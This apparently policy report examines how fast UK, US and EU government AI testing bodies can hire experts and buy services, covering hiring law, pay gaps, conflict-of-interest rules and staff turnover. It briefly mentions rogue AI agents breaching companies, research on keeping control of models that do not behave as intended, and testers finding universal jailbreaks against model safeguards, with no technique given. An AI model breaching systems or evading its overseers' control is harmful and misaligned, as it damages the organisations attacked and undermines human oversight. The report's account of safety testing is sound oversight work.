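# Can government AI testing bodies hire and contract fast enough to matter?

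## What the testing bodies do and how long government hiring and buying normally take

A government AI testing body is a public office that runs technical tests on advanced AI models to find out, for instance, whether they could help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. It passes the results to ministers, officials and often the company that made the model. Britain and the United States both announced such a body in November 2023, and the European Union set up its own in 2024. The work requires people who understand the newest models in detail, and many of them work for the companies that build those models. Yet testing bodies start from much the same slow hiring and buying rules as other government offices, while the companies now release new models every few weeks.

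### The three testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release. Its research covers cyber misuse, the strength of companies' safeguards, whether models behave as their makers intend, and how far people could keep control of one that did not. The government created it without legal power to demand access to a model. Companies give its staff access by agreement and get help with their own safety decisions in return.

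The American testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. Since the 2025 renaming, its main job has been to test for capabilities that threaten national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. Companies take part voluntarily. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which is also voluntary (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).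 It did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It has also become less clear whom the center answers to. Two former officials told the Associated Press about a recent request that its officials report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

The European body is the AI Office, part of the European Commission's directorate for digital policy. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Model makers must cooperate. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents from them, Article 92 lets it evaluate their models, with outside experts if it wishes, and Article 101 lets it fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission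 gained these powers on 2 August 2026.

Because of this legal difference, speed matters more for AISI and CAISI, which have to be ready when a company offers access, than for the AI Office, which can choose when to test a model. Still, if the AI Office publishes a finding months after a release, the company may have already replaced the model.

### An ordinary federal hire

Most US federal civilian jobs, about 1.2 million of them in September 2024, are in the "competitive service", where anyone eligible may apply and the agency must choose by relative merit. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes the steps up to the job offer.

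An executive order of October 2025 requires every agency to set up a hiring committee that approves each vacancy before anyone fills it. For most of the nine months before that, a government-wide freeze stopped ordinary hiring, with exceptions for national security and a few other fields.

Staff then describe the job through a job analysis, which lists its tasks and the knowledge and skills each one needs. An agency that has filled the same job before can often reuse the old analysis, but it needs a new one for a post unlike any other it has. Hiring a specialist to attack AI models and find their weaknesses will probably require a new analysis, at least the first time. The agency then posts a vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site. Regulations list eighteen things the notice must contain. The Merit Hiring Plan, which the Trump administration issued in May 2025, also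 requires four essay questions in notices for all but the most junior grades. One of them asks how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

Once the notice closes, personnel staff check which applicants are eligible (in most cases only US citizens are), then which of those are qualified, and then rank the qualified ones. For years many offices ranked applicants by asking them to score themselves, often from one to five. About 90% of openly competed notices relied only on such a questionnaire and a résumé review by personnel staff, according to *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group. The 2025 plan forbids using self-scoring for ranking and requires at least one technical or alternative assessment. The agency sets a passing score and sends the names above it to the hiring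 manager, and military veterans who qualify for "veterans' preference" get an advantage in the ordering. A technical test will find a testing body better people than self-scoring does, but someone who knows the field has to write and mark it.

The manager interviews candidates, with the agency deciding how many to see and how many times, and then makes an offer. The recruit goes through a background check and works out a notice period before starting. Work on secret material also requires a security clearance, which can add months. Model testers could easily need one. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* points out that staff may need clearances just to judge whether a model could leak protected data.

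All this took 101 days on average in fiscal 2024, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) uses that average as the starting point for a target of 80 days. The Federation of American Scientists divides the 101 days into 55 from the request to hire until the candidate accepts, and 46 from acceptance to the start date. A legal power to skip job notices and rankings can shorten only the first part, not the background check or the candidate's notice period.

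A testing body may need more than 101 days to hire someone. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, took 105.4 days on average to fill 45 IT management jobs in fiscal 2024, as FedScoop reported in *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog’s own timeframes, OIG finds* (2026). Its personnel office attributed the delay to interview panels with subject experts, detailed checks of qualifications and sometimes several rounds of interviews, all steps a testing body would want to keep. The count may also start late. GAO's inspector general asked for better records of when a hiring action begins, and GAO partly resisted. Lead time is the span from deciding that a person or service is needed to the first day of work. It includes the time a team spends arguing for a post before it files the request, but the statistics may not. OPM acknowledges in its *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance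 Plan* (2026) that it lacks complete and reliable hiring data for the whole government.

*Hiring times down, but still not fast enough* (Federal News Network, July 2011) put the average federal hiring time at just over 100 days, down from roughly 180 a year earlier, against a goal of 80. Fifteen years later, neither the average nor the goal has changed much. The Merit Hiring Plan repeats the 80-day goal and adds monthly progress reports from each agency, which OPM began collecting on 30 June 2025. The 101-day average predates the plan, so it isn't evidence that the plan has failed, but the record gives little reason for optimism.

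### An ordinary contract

A testing body that cannot hire an expert can pay a firm to do the work. In an ordinary competitive purchase, officials write down what they need, research the market, publish a notice, issue a request for proposals, score the bids against announced criteria, and sign with the winner. For larger purchases, section 1708 of title 41 of the US Code requires the notice to run for 15 days before the request goes out and gives bidders at least 30 days to answer. At least 45 days therefore pass before anyone reads a bid, although purchases of ordinary commercial products can go faster. Drafting the requirement and scoring the bids add more time, and the whole process commonly takes several months to a year for specialised technical services. A losing bidder may then protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide, about as long as an average hire takes. A prompt protest normally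 freezes the contract in the meantime.

The slowest arrangement in the range is a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that an outside organisation runs for a government sponsor under a long-term contract. NIST, CAISSI's parent, already has one for cybersecurity. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first notice for it came out on 22 April 2013, and the contract with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several such centers, was signed on 24 September 2014. The process took 17 months, though it set up a whole institution rather than buying a batch of tests.

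Delays also grow when the seller does not know federal procurement rules, and most commercial AI developers do not, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The brief also argues that the rules deter some firms from bidding. It is about agencies buying AI tools, but the same would hold for a small company that builds evaluations and has never sold to a government.

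### Britain and the European Union

The British process is much the same. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, and the independent Civil Service Commission polices the rule. A department advertises, sifts the applications, interviews, and then vets its chosen candidate. For contracts, under the Procurement Act 2023, a department publishes a tender notice, assesses the bids, and in most cases waits eight working days before signing so that losing bidders can object.

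The EU's route to a permanent post is longer. Candidates must pass an open competition, which the European Personnel Selection Office runs for all the institutions, and join a reserve list before a Commission department can interview them and make an offer. The competition alone can take about a year. The EU buys through calls for tender, with minimum bidding periods and a standstill before the contract is signed, so its pace of buying is closer to that of Britain and the United States.

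### What "fast enough" means

Whether a testing body can hire and buy quickly enough depends on two deadlines. The first is the model's launch, because a company that shares a model beforehand usually gives outside testers days, or at most a few weeks. The second is the company's next model release, when findings about the old model start to lose their value.

Google's releases in autumn 2026 show how tight the second deadline has become. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is about one model every twelve days. At that rate, an agency that opened an average hire on the day of one release would see about eight more releases before the recruit started. If the three gaps between the four releases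 filled the whole seven weeks, the average gap would be sixteen days and the agency would see six.

| Lead time | Days | Releases missed, one every 12 days | Releases missed, one every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US target for a federal hire | 80 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| US average for a federal hire | 101 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| GAO's average for an IT manager | 105 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| Contract for NIST's cybersecurity research center | 520 | 42 | 32 |

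Google may not keep releasing models as fast as it did in these seven weeks. But a testing body also has to watch OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so new models reach it more often than the table shows.

The first deadline is even harder to meet. Suppose a company warns a testing body three weeks before it hands over a model and then allows two weeks for tests. Anyone brought in to help must start within 35 days, but the average federal candidate has not accepted an offer by then. In general, a new person or contract can help with a particular model only if the lead time is shorter than the warning plus the access period, and ordinary hires and competed contracts take far longer. Policy can also change faster than agencies can hire. If CAISSI had opened a vacancy on 4 August 2026, when news came out that the White House had finalised its hacking tests, an average hire would have started work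 on 13 November.

In the strict sense, help is "fast enough" if it arrives in time for the model that prompted the need. Only staff already in post, or a contract already signed, can reliably manage that. In a looser sense, help is fast enough if it arrives while the question it was meant to answer is still open and stays long enough to be worth the effort. By the looser standard, a lead time of a few weeks is comfortably fast enough, three or four months is tolerable with planning, and a year is risky because the field may have changed by then.

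One reasonable argument for worrying less about slow hiring is that skill at testing outlasts any one model. AISI's listed research areas, such as cyber misuse, safeguards and control, are not tied to a particular model, and Inspect, its free software for building evaluations, works on new models as well as old. If Google keeps up its autumn pace, a recruit who stays two years will see about sixty releases, so missing the first eight is a modest loss. On this view, a testing body should plan its hiring a year ahead, choose carefully and stop worrying about how long it takes.

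For permanent staff that is mostly right, but it depends on good candidates still being available on day 101 and staying once hired. GAO's inspector general warned that people may take other jobs while they wait, FedScoop reported. Those with the most offers are presumably the most likely to go. The Federation of American Scientists notes that 33,802 federal civil servants quit in fiscal 2023 after less than a year. Someone who leaves after one year will have seen about thirty releases, so missing eight is a large loss by comparison.

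### Why the rules exist, and what they ask of an expert

Government hiring and buying are slow partly because the rules are meant to make them fair. Before 1883, US federal jobs went largely to political supporters and personal connections under the spoils system. The Pendleton Act of that year replaced it with open competition on merit. Public notices give strangers the same chance to apply as a manager's former colleagues, and ranking the applicants makes it harder for the manager to favour those colleagues. Open bidding similarly guards against favouritism in contracts, and it lets the government compare prices to get taxpayers value for money. The America First Policy Institute accepts that the ranking rules began as a guard against favouritism but argues that they now "merely stall the process".

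That may be fair for many jobs, but the case for relaxing the safeguard is less clear in AI testing, because the expert community is small and its members tend to know one another. AISI's published list of leaders includes people who ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Testing frontier models would be hard without such people, but outsiders can reasonably want to know how a testing body chose them.

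Financial interests are a more serious concern than friendships. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to take part personally and substantially in a particular government matter that would affect their financial interests. The ban also covers the interests of a spouse or minor child, an outside employer, and anyone with whom the employee is negotiating for a job. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is wilful.

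An engineer who leaves Google for CAISSI and still owns Google shares may not work on a government evaluation of a Google model, because the result could move the share price. The engineer can either recuse, which means stepping back from every matter that could affect the shares, or divest, which means selling them. If CAISSI had tested all four of Google's autumn models, recusal would have kept this engineer off four evaluations in seven weeks, and perhaps off evaluations of rivals' models too, since bad news for a rival can be good news for Google. An official who sells on the government's ethics advice can defer US capital gains tax by moving the money into Treasury bonds or diversified funds. Ethics officials can also waive the ban where the financial interest is too small to matter, and regulations exempt small holdings in listed companies.

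Shares in a private company are a harder problem, because there may be no ready buyer. The Federation of American Scientists mentions such equity as a further complication in hiring senior researchers. The America First Policy Institute says that joining the government would mean selling most of one's equity in private tech companies. That overstates the law, since the ethics rule the institute cites allows recusal instead. But it is about right in practice for a small testing body, because only a handful of companies make the models that matter, and an expert who must avoid one or two of them has little left to do.

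The European equivalents rely on staff rules. The EU's Staff Regulations forbid officials to keep a stake in a firm under their institution's authority if the stake might impair their independence. British civil servants must declare such interests and follow their department's instructions. Neither rule carries a criminal penalty like the one in section 208.

An expert who gets through all this will usually take a large pay cut. In 2025 the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. A few senior posts, most of them needing Senate confirmation, could pay up to $250,600, which was also the most an ordinary employee could receive including bonuses. The America First Policy Institute compares these ceilings with a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, a figure from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that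 new PhDs joining such companies often receive twice the ordinary federal cap, or about $390,000, and senior researchers five times or more, which is close to a million. These industry figures should be discounted somewhat, because both groups want the government to spend more on AI expertise and industry pay includes shares that can fall in value. Even with a third taken off, the median would be about $333,000, well above the top of the ordinary scale.

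Faster paperwork does not close that gap. Direct hire is the US power to appoint qualified people without ranking them. The America First Policy Institute, which favours every hiring shortcut it discusses, says direct hire makes it easier to choose among candidates, but that attracting suitable ones is the greater challenge.

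## Britain: the AI Security Institute's exemption from open competition

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to fix both slow hiring and low pay. Since 2024 it has been able to appoint some technical specialists without the open competition that the law requires for other civil servants, and it pays its technical staff about twice the normal salary for their grade. AISI got the faster hiring by persuading a regulator to use a power from 2010 in a new way, without a new law from Parliament.

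### Section 12 and class approvals

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions to the Act's rule that hiring be on merit and by open competition. The head of the Commission reminded departments of this in an August 2024 letter (Stuart, 2024). An exception must be justified either by the needs of the civil service or by its participation in a government employment scheme. AISI relies on the first justification.

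The Commission has defined ten exceptions, including temporary appointments, secondments (loans of staff from another employer), highly specialist skills and the return of former civil servants. A department can usually make such an appointment on its own authority for up to two years. According to the Civil Service Commission's annual report (2025), the department needs the Commission's prior approval if the appointment will last longer, if the same person held another exception in the past twelve months, or if the job is at or above pay band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, the level of a director. It also needs approval if the salary is at or above the bottom of that band, whatever the person's grade.

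The salary trigger affected AISI. Its June 2026 job notice, *Director AISI*, lists a salary range of £100,000 to £162,500, so the threshold is about £100,000. AISI pays many engineers and scientists more than that, including some who manage nobody. For each of them, it would have had to send the Commission a business case and wait for an answer before making a firm offer.

AISI took the problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. The people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI's department argued that it had to set up the team quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission agreed and piloted a "class approval". It normally considers one named person at a time, but under a class approval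 it sets the number of places and the conditions in advance, and the department fills the places without seeking approval for each one.

The exemption's conditions limited which types of role AISI could fill without open competition and how it chose people. Candidates had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report its appointments. The exemption first covered a small number of people. The Commission raised the limit after AISI tightened its processes and reporting, but does not give the new figure in its account. The Commission has since given class approvals to other organisations, including one that let the Ministry of Defence bring Australians into Britain's nuclear submarine programme on loans of up to five years.

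Without the class approval, AISI would probably still have got permission for most of its engineers one at a time. The Commission considered 461 cases in 2024–25, approved 421 as submitted and refused eight. It refused none of the 126 requests for a new appointment at pay band 2 or an equivalent salary. But the class approval spared AISI the wait and uncertainty, which matter a good deal when a candidate has another offer.

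The Commission had reason to be careful. Brecknell (2024) reported in *Appointments row* that the new Labour government was accused of cronyism in the summer of 2024, after departments used exceptions to appoint several senior officials with links to the party. The row concerned other parts of government, but it led the Commission to review how departments used exceptions. It was largely satisfied, but found that departments had not fully justified some appointments or the length of others. It told departments to record why they could not run a competition, how they found each person, and what conflicts of interest they had considered.

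It also began publishing exceptions at pay band 2 and above every month, and every six months it publishes the names of people hired at that level under class approvals. Outsiders can therefore see who got AISI's best-paid jobs, but not who else was considered.

### How many people, and how quickly

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists fifteen AISI recruits, whom the department reported between 4 April and 24 October 2025, or about two a month. All fifteen took 24-month temporary appointments, in jobs ranging from software engineer to head of testing and chief information security officer. The other eighteen people on the list, most of them lawyers at the competition regulator, were on secondment, so only AISI used the power to recruit staff of its own.

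Fifteen is a minimum, because the list leaves out people whose names the department redacted and anyone earning less than about £100,000, whom the department can appoint by itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, reported 14 exceptions of all kinds between 4 July and 19 August 2024 in its *Response* to a freedom of information request. In its *Response* to a similar request, DSIT said that many of the recent exceptions were for technical staff on short appointments at AISI. DSIT gave no separate figure for AISI in either reply.

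How long each hire took is less clear. Candidates expect companies to take one week, and the Commission does not claim that AISI matched this. AISI's own selection process makes a week look unlikely. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists the steps for technical jobs as a CV and short statement, one or two skills tests, and two to four interviews, including a conversation with the leadership. At two tests or interviews a week, that would take between one and a half and three weeks. Recruits then need background checks, and some need a visa. They must also work out any notice they owe a current employer, which for senior staff in Britain is often one to three months.

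A reasonable guess is that hiring takes one to four months from application to first day, with notice periods causing most of the variation. The class approval removes the weeks of advertising and the wait for the regulator, but it doesn't shorten notice periods. The AI Security Institute also seems to be shortening the early stages by collecting candidates before it has a vacancy. At least four of the eight listings on its jobs board in October 2026 were invitations to express interest.

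The dates are public for one AISI appointment, that of its director, though this was a senior post advertised in the ordinary way. The recruitment pack is dated 3 June 2026. Henry de Zoete's appointment became public 79 days later, on 21 August, in UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By 7 September a parliamentary committee was writing to him as director, so the hire took at most 96 days from the date of the pack, close to the 101-day average for a US federal hire. De Zoete also had a head start because he was already working part time for the government as an AI and investment adviser, as Trendall (2026) reported in March in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*.

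### Pay

AISI pays technical staff the ordinary civil service salary for their grade plus a "technical talent allowance", which they receive as normal pay and can spend on anything. Its 2026 job notice, *Research Scientist, AISI*, offers three levels. The last column of the table compares each with a package of $500,000, roughly the Levels.fyi median for engineers at AI companies. That is £372,000 at the spring 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound.

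| Level | Civil service base | Technical allowance | Total | Share of a $500,000 package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 | 23–26% |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 | 28–31% |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 | 34–36% |

A scientist who joins AISI at the top of Level 6, on £135,000, instead of taking an offer at the company median gives up about £237,000 a year, or £474,000 over a 24-month term. AISI also contributes 28.97% of salary to her pension, which would be £39,110 if it counts the whole £135,000 and £19,923 if it counts only the base. Either could be right, because the job notice calculates the contribution on total pay but the careers page mentions base salary. Including the pension, AISI's offer is worth 42% to 47% of the company's. Without the allowance, it would be worth 18% before pension. The median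 is also weighted towards American salaries, so the real gap for someone living in London is probably smaller.

The pay gap is much larger for the most sought-after people. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that most AISI staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and that many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Some described the job as a government "tour of duty". The £145,000 limit is almost exactly the ceiling of the main US federal pay scale. So AISI pays its specialists well above what the British civil service would otherwise give them, but roughly what an American agency can already pay its most senior ordinary staff.

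Pay is tighter at the top of the organisation. AISI's notice for a director calculates the pension on a salary of £100,000, and a director who started there would earn less than any Level 5 scientist. In 2026 AISI advertised a post at £44,620, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, to prepare senior pay cases, work on the technical allowance and on retention, and develop "non-standard reward approaches". It told applicants that these were among the top priorities of its director and chief technical officer. After nearly three years of the special pay design, AISI's leaders evidently did not think they had solved the problem.

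A lack of funding does not seem to be holding salaries down. Paying 100 specialists at the top of Level 6, with full pension, would cost £17.4 million a year. Raising each salary by £50,000 would add about £6.5 million, which is small compared with AISI's funding.

### Nationality and clearance

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. For other jobs it must follow the civil service nationality rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar. The head of AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, is a 25-year-old American who came to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

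The open rule does not seem to cover every campaign. AISI's notice for research scientists, a technical job, applies the ordinary nationality rules and excludes visa sponsorship. AISI may have run that campaign as a standard open competition, or someone may have pasted in the department's usual wording. In either case, section 12 does not lift these restrictions, because it concerns competition and leaves nationality to other law. A government that copied the exception would still have to deal with its citizenship rules separately.

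Security vetting is a harder limit to overcome. AISI does not require it for every role, but the two common levels, the counter-terrorism check and security clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed vetting, which gives access to the most secret material, usually requires ten years. An engineer who moves from California on a 24-month contract would therefore typically become eligible for clearance about when the contract ends. Such recruits can test a commercial chatbot by attacking it, but they are of little use for work on classified threats, and AISI does some of its work with the intelligence agencies.

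### Staff numbers and money

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, its chair, has said that when he arrived in June 2023 the department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI. Later counts are not fully consistent with each other.

| Date | All staff | Technical staff | Source |
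|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | about 250 | about 90 | AISI, reported by Transformer |
| May 2026 | "roughly 100" | not given | The New York Times |
| June 2026 | about 200 | over 100 | AISI's director notice |

The 2025 figures come from *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article in Transformer, an online publication on AI policy. The New York Times number matches the size of the technical team, so the reporter probably left out everyone else. The fall from 250 to 200 is harder to explain. If both counts are right and cover the same people, AISI lost at least fifty staff in ten months while its technical team grew. The losses would all have come from policy, operations and support, which would have shrunk from about 160 people to under 100. No announcement of such a cut accompanied the figures. More likely, the larger number included contractors, secondees or civil servants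 on loan.

Parts of the 2026 notice were probably written earlier, because it refers to what AISI had done "in less than two years" when AISI was already more than two and a half years old. The safest reading is that AISI grew from one specialist to about 90 in a little over two years, a net gain of three to four a month, and that growth then slowed sharply.

The taskforce began with £100 million, Transformer reported. By May 2026 the New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million, or about $480 million. Neither figure is an annual budget. The newspaper compared the £360 million with the roughly $10 million that the American center was due to receive in 2026, which exaggerates the difference because the British figure covers several years. Spread over the six years from 2023 to 2029, £360 million would be £60 million a year, about eight times the American sum. If it covers only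 the first three years, it would be £120 million a year, about sixteen times the American sum. AISI also passes some of its money on through its Alignment Project, which has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside research teams.

### Two-year terms and turnover

Someone on a temporary appointment can stay past two years only if the Commission approves an extension. Moving to a permanent job requires a further assessment, through a fair and merit-based process that the Commission must also approve. The Commission considered 39 such conversions across government in 2024–25. The first of the fifteen AISI recruits on the 2025 list will finish their terms around the spring of 2027. If all 100 members of the technical team were on two-year terms and nobody's term was extended, AISI would need to replace fifty people a year, about one a week. The real number is lower because some staff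 came through ordinary competitions, but AISI will now always need to hire quickly.

The senior team has already turned over. Ollie Ilott, the founding director, became interim director general for AI in the parent department in August 2025, according to DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. A year later he left to lead a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director from autumn 2025, as first reported in Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He returned to GCHQ when de Zoete took over.

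The losses look heavier on the scientific side. AISI's careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as its former research director. Irving had left Google DeepMind to take the job. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and a former OpenAI employee, had divided her time since August 2025 between AISI and advising the prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

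In June 2026 AISI was advertising for a chief research officer to lead it jointly with the director, and in October it was still inviting interest in the research director's job. By 30 November the two people signing as its directors, in the de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, were de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer. Burnikell had been with the project since the 2023 taskforce and had led AISI's research teams, so the institute retained some experience. In the meantime, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained as chair of that committee that AISI had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members would be away.

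It is unclear how many engineers have left AISI for the companies it tests, as its annual review and job notices contain no turnover figure. Other moves include a senior strategist who left in October 2026 to run a charitable foundation and at least two people who came to AISI from the EU's AI Office. Officials in the most senior jobs need clearance before they take outside work, and since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has also handled those cases. *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025) records that the Commission considered twenty of them in the first seven weeks.

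A case at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, suggests how such a move could go wrong. Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic while he was still ARIA's chair. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he resigned from ARIA in September 2026, after safeguards against the conflict of interest had lasted five days. MPs asked how the arrangement had been cleared.

### Ian Hogarth's shares

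Hogarth raised the opposite problem. He was a technology investor and an early backer of Anthropic, and he still owned a stake in the company, which AISI would test, when he joined the government. The New York Times reported that he sold the stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. He still chairs AISI.

Hogarth gave up a large potential gain by selling his Anthropic stake. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion, 225 times as much. A £10,000 holding at the earlier price would have grown to £2.25 million, before dilution from later share issues. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right.

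Selling the shares was a better safeguard than recusal would have been. Anthropic is one of the three or four companies that matter most to AISI, and a chair who left the room whenever it came up could do little of the job. But Hogarth sold after he had joined, so for a time he held both the position and the shares. Selling also removed only the future gain. He kept his friendships and reputation in the industry, which the government presumably wanted. The larger difficulty is that few engineers would sell valuable company shares to take a two-year contract at £135,000.

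### What the staff have produced

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological weapons found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject. AISI also ran a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. It used outside testers for part of this work, including through a contest with the firm Grey Swan.

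Beaumont was describing his own institute, so companies' own publications are better evidence. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 on working with AISI to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, also discloses AISI's findings, and the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks within hours, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). A company gains some credit from showing that a government tested its model, but it has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

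The clearest example of speed came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Its testers were already on staff, some of them probably because the class approval had let AISI make quick offers a year or two earlier. Britain's technology secretary told reporters that other governments then wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

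It is less certain how much credit the exemption deserves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. Their evidence is the Commission's own article, which quotes only the regulator and AISI. Over the same period, AISI also benefited from £100 million in initial funding, the prime minister's personal backing, and a role that let it deal with companies directly. Hogarth told Transformer that AISI could operate like "great startups within government", and freedom over hiring was only one part of that.

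A strong team also needs models to test, and voluntary access can stop. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. At Google's autumn pace of a release every twelve to sixteen days, a 17-day gap would cover at least one new model.

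### What another country could copy

The class approval is the easiest part to copy, since it needs only a body that has the legal power to waive competition and is willing to do so in advance. The fixed number of places, the published names, and interviews hard enough to replace the ranking of applicants seem worth keeping. A country without an independent regulator could give the task to its civil service ministry, but that would be a weaker safeguard because the ministry would be checking appointments its own government wanted.

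Other governments could copy the allowance too, as long as the finance ministry agrees and the government accepts that a scientist may earn more than the director. Opening technical jobs to foreigners would be harder in the United States and the EU, where citizenship rules cover most posts. No rule can reproduce London's supply of candidates from Google DeepMind and several universities, who can take the job without moving.

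A government copying this exemption would do well to decide at the start who can extend contracts and what test a temporary specialist must pass to become permanent, which would take almost no effort. Two-year terms help justify skipping open competition because they make the exception plainly temporary, but they also mean that the first recruits' contracts start to run out just as the testing body is getting good at its work.

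## United States: fast hiring powers and a small staff at the federal AI testing center

Existing law already gives CAISI, the federal AI testing center, several ways to hire quickly, whereas Britain's AISI had to persuade a regulator before it could skip open competition. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can appoint technical staff without ranking applicants, runs its own pay system, and may pay a few experts far more than the ordinary federal ceiling. Even so, CAISI is much smaller than AISI, and two of its directors left within about three months in 2026.

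### Direct hire at NIST

CAISI, as the center was then called, advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" to build tests for AI systems, track foreign competitors and brief officials. It used direct hire, which covers jobs where qualified people are scarce. NIST's personnel office sends the hiring manager every applicant who meets the minimum requirements, without scoring them or giving veterans preference. NIST can also fill several posts from one notice and pass applications to other managers with similar openings, so a strong candidate who is not chosen for one job may not have to apply again.

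Some of the old process remains. NIST still has to post a notice, and laid-off federal employees who score 85 or more get priority. The government classifies the job as IT work, so every applicant has to show a year of technical work at a suitable level, as well as experience in "attention to detail" and "customer service". A degree does not count, so someone fresh from a PhD in machine learning would have to present the research as work experience, on a résumé of at most two pages, to personnel staff who may not know the field. Applicants also see the four essay questions from the Merit Hiring Plan, but answering is optional and nobody scores the answers.

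NIST does not seem to publish how long the center's hires take, but government-wide averages give a rough idea of how much time direct hire can save. If direct hire cut the time before a candidate accepts from 55 days to 20, a recruit would start on day 66, because the later steps would take as long as before. That is about a third sooner than average, but nearly twice the 35 days that a testing body might have between hearing of a new model and losing access to it.

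The institute's early hiring roughly fits these figures. The government announced the institute in November 2023, and Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported a batch of leadership hires in mid-April 2024, more than five months later. Two of the hires came from other parts of the federal government, one came from the University of Southern California, and one was on leave from Stanford, so these four did not have to leave a company. Hiring then sped up. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation in February 2025, according to Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025). Probation usually lasts a year, so NIST must have recruited most of them within about the previous twelve months.

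NIST can extend these appointments to as long as four years without another competition, twice the term that AISI's specialists get. But it can also impose a one-year trial period, after which recruits are dismissed unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them serves the public interest. An engineer who leaves a company and does good work for a year could still lose the job if the agency doesn't issue the certification.

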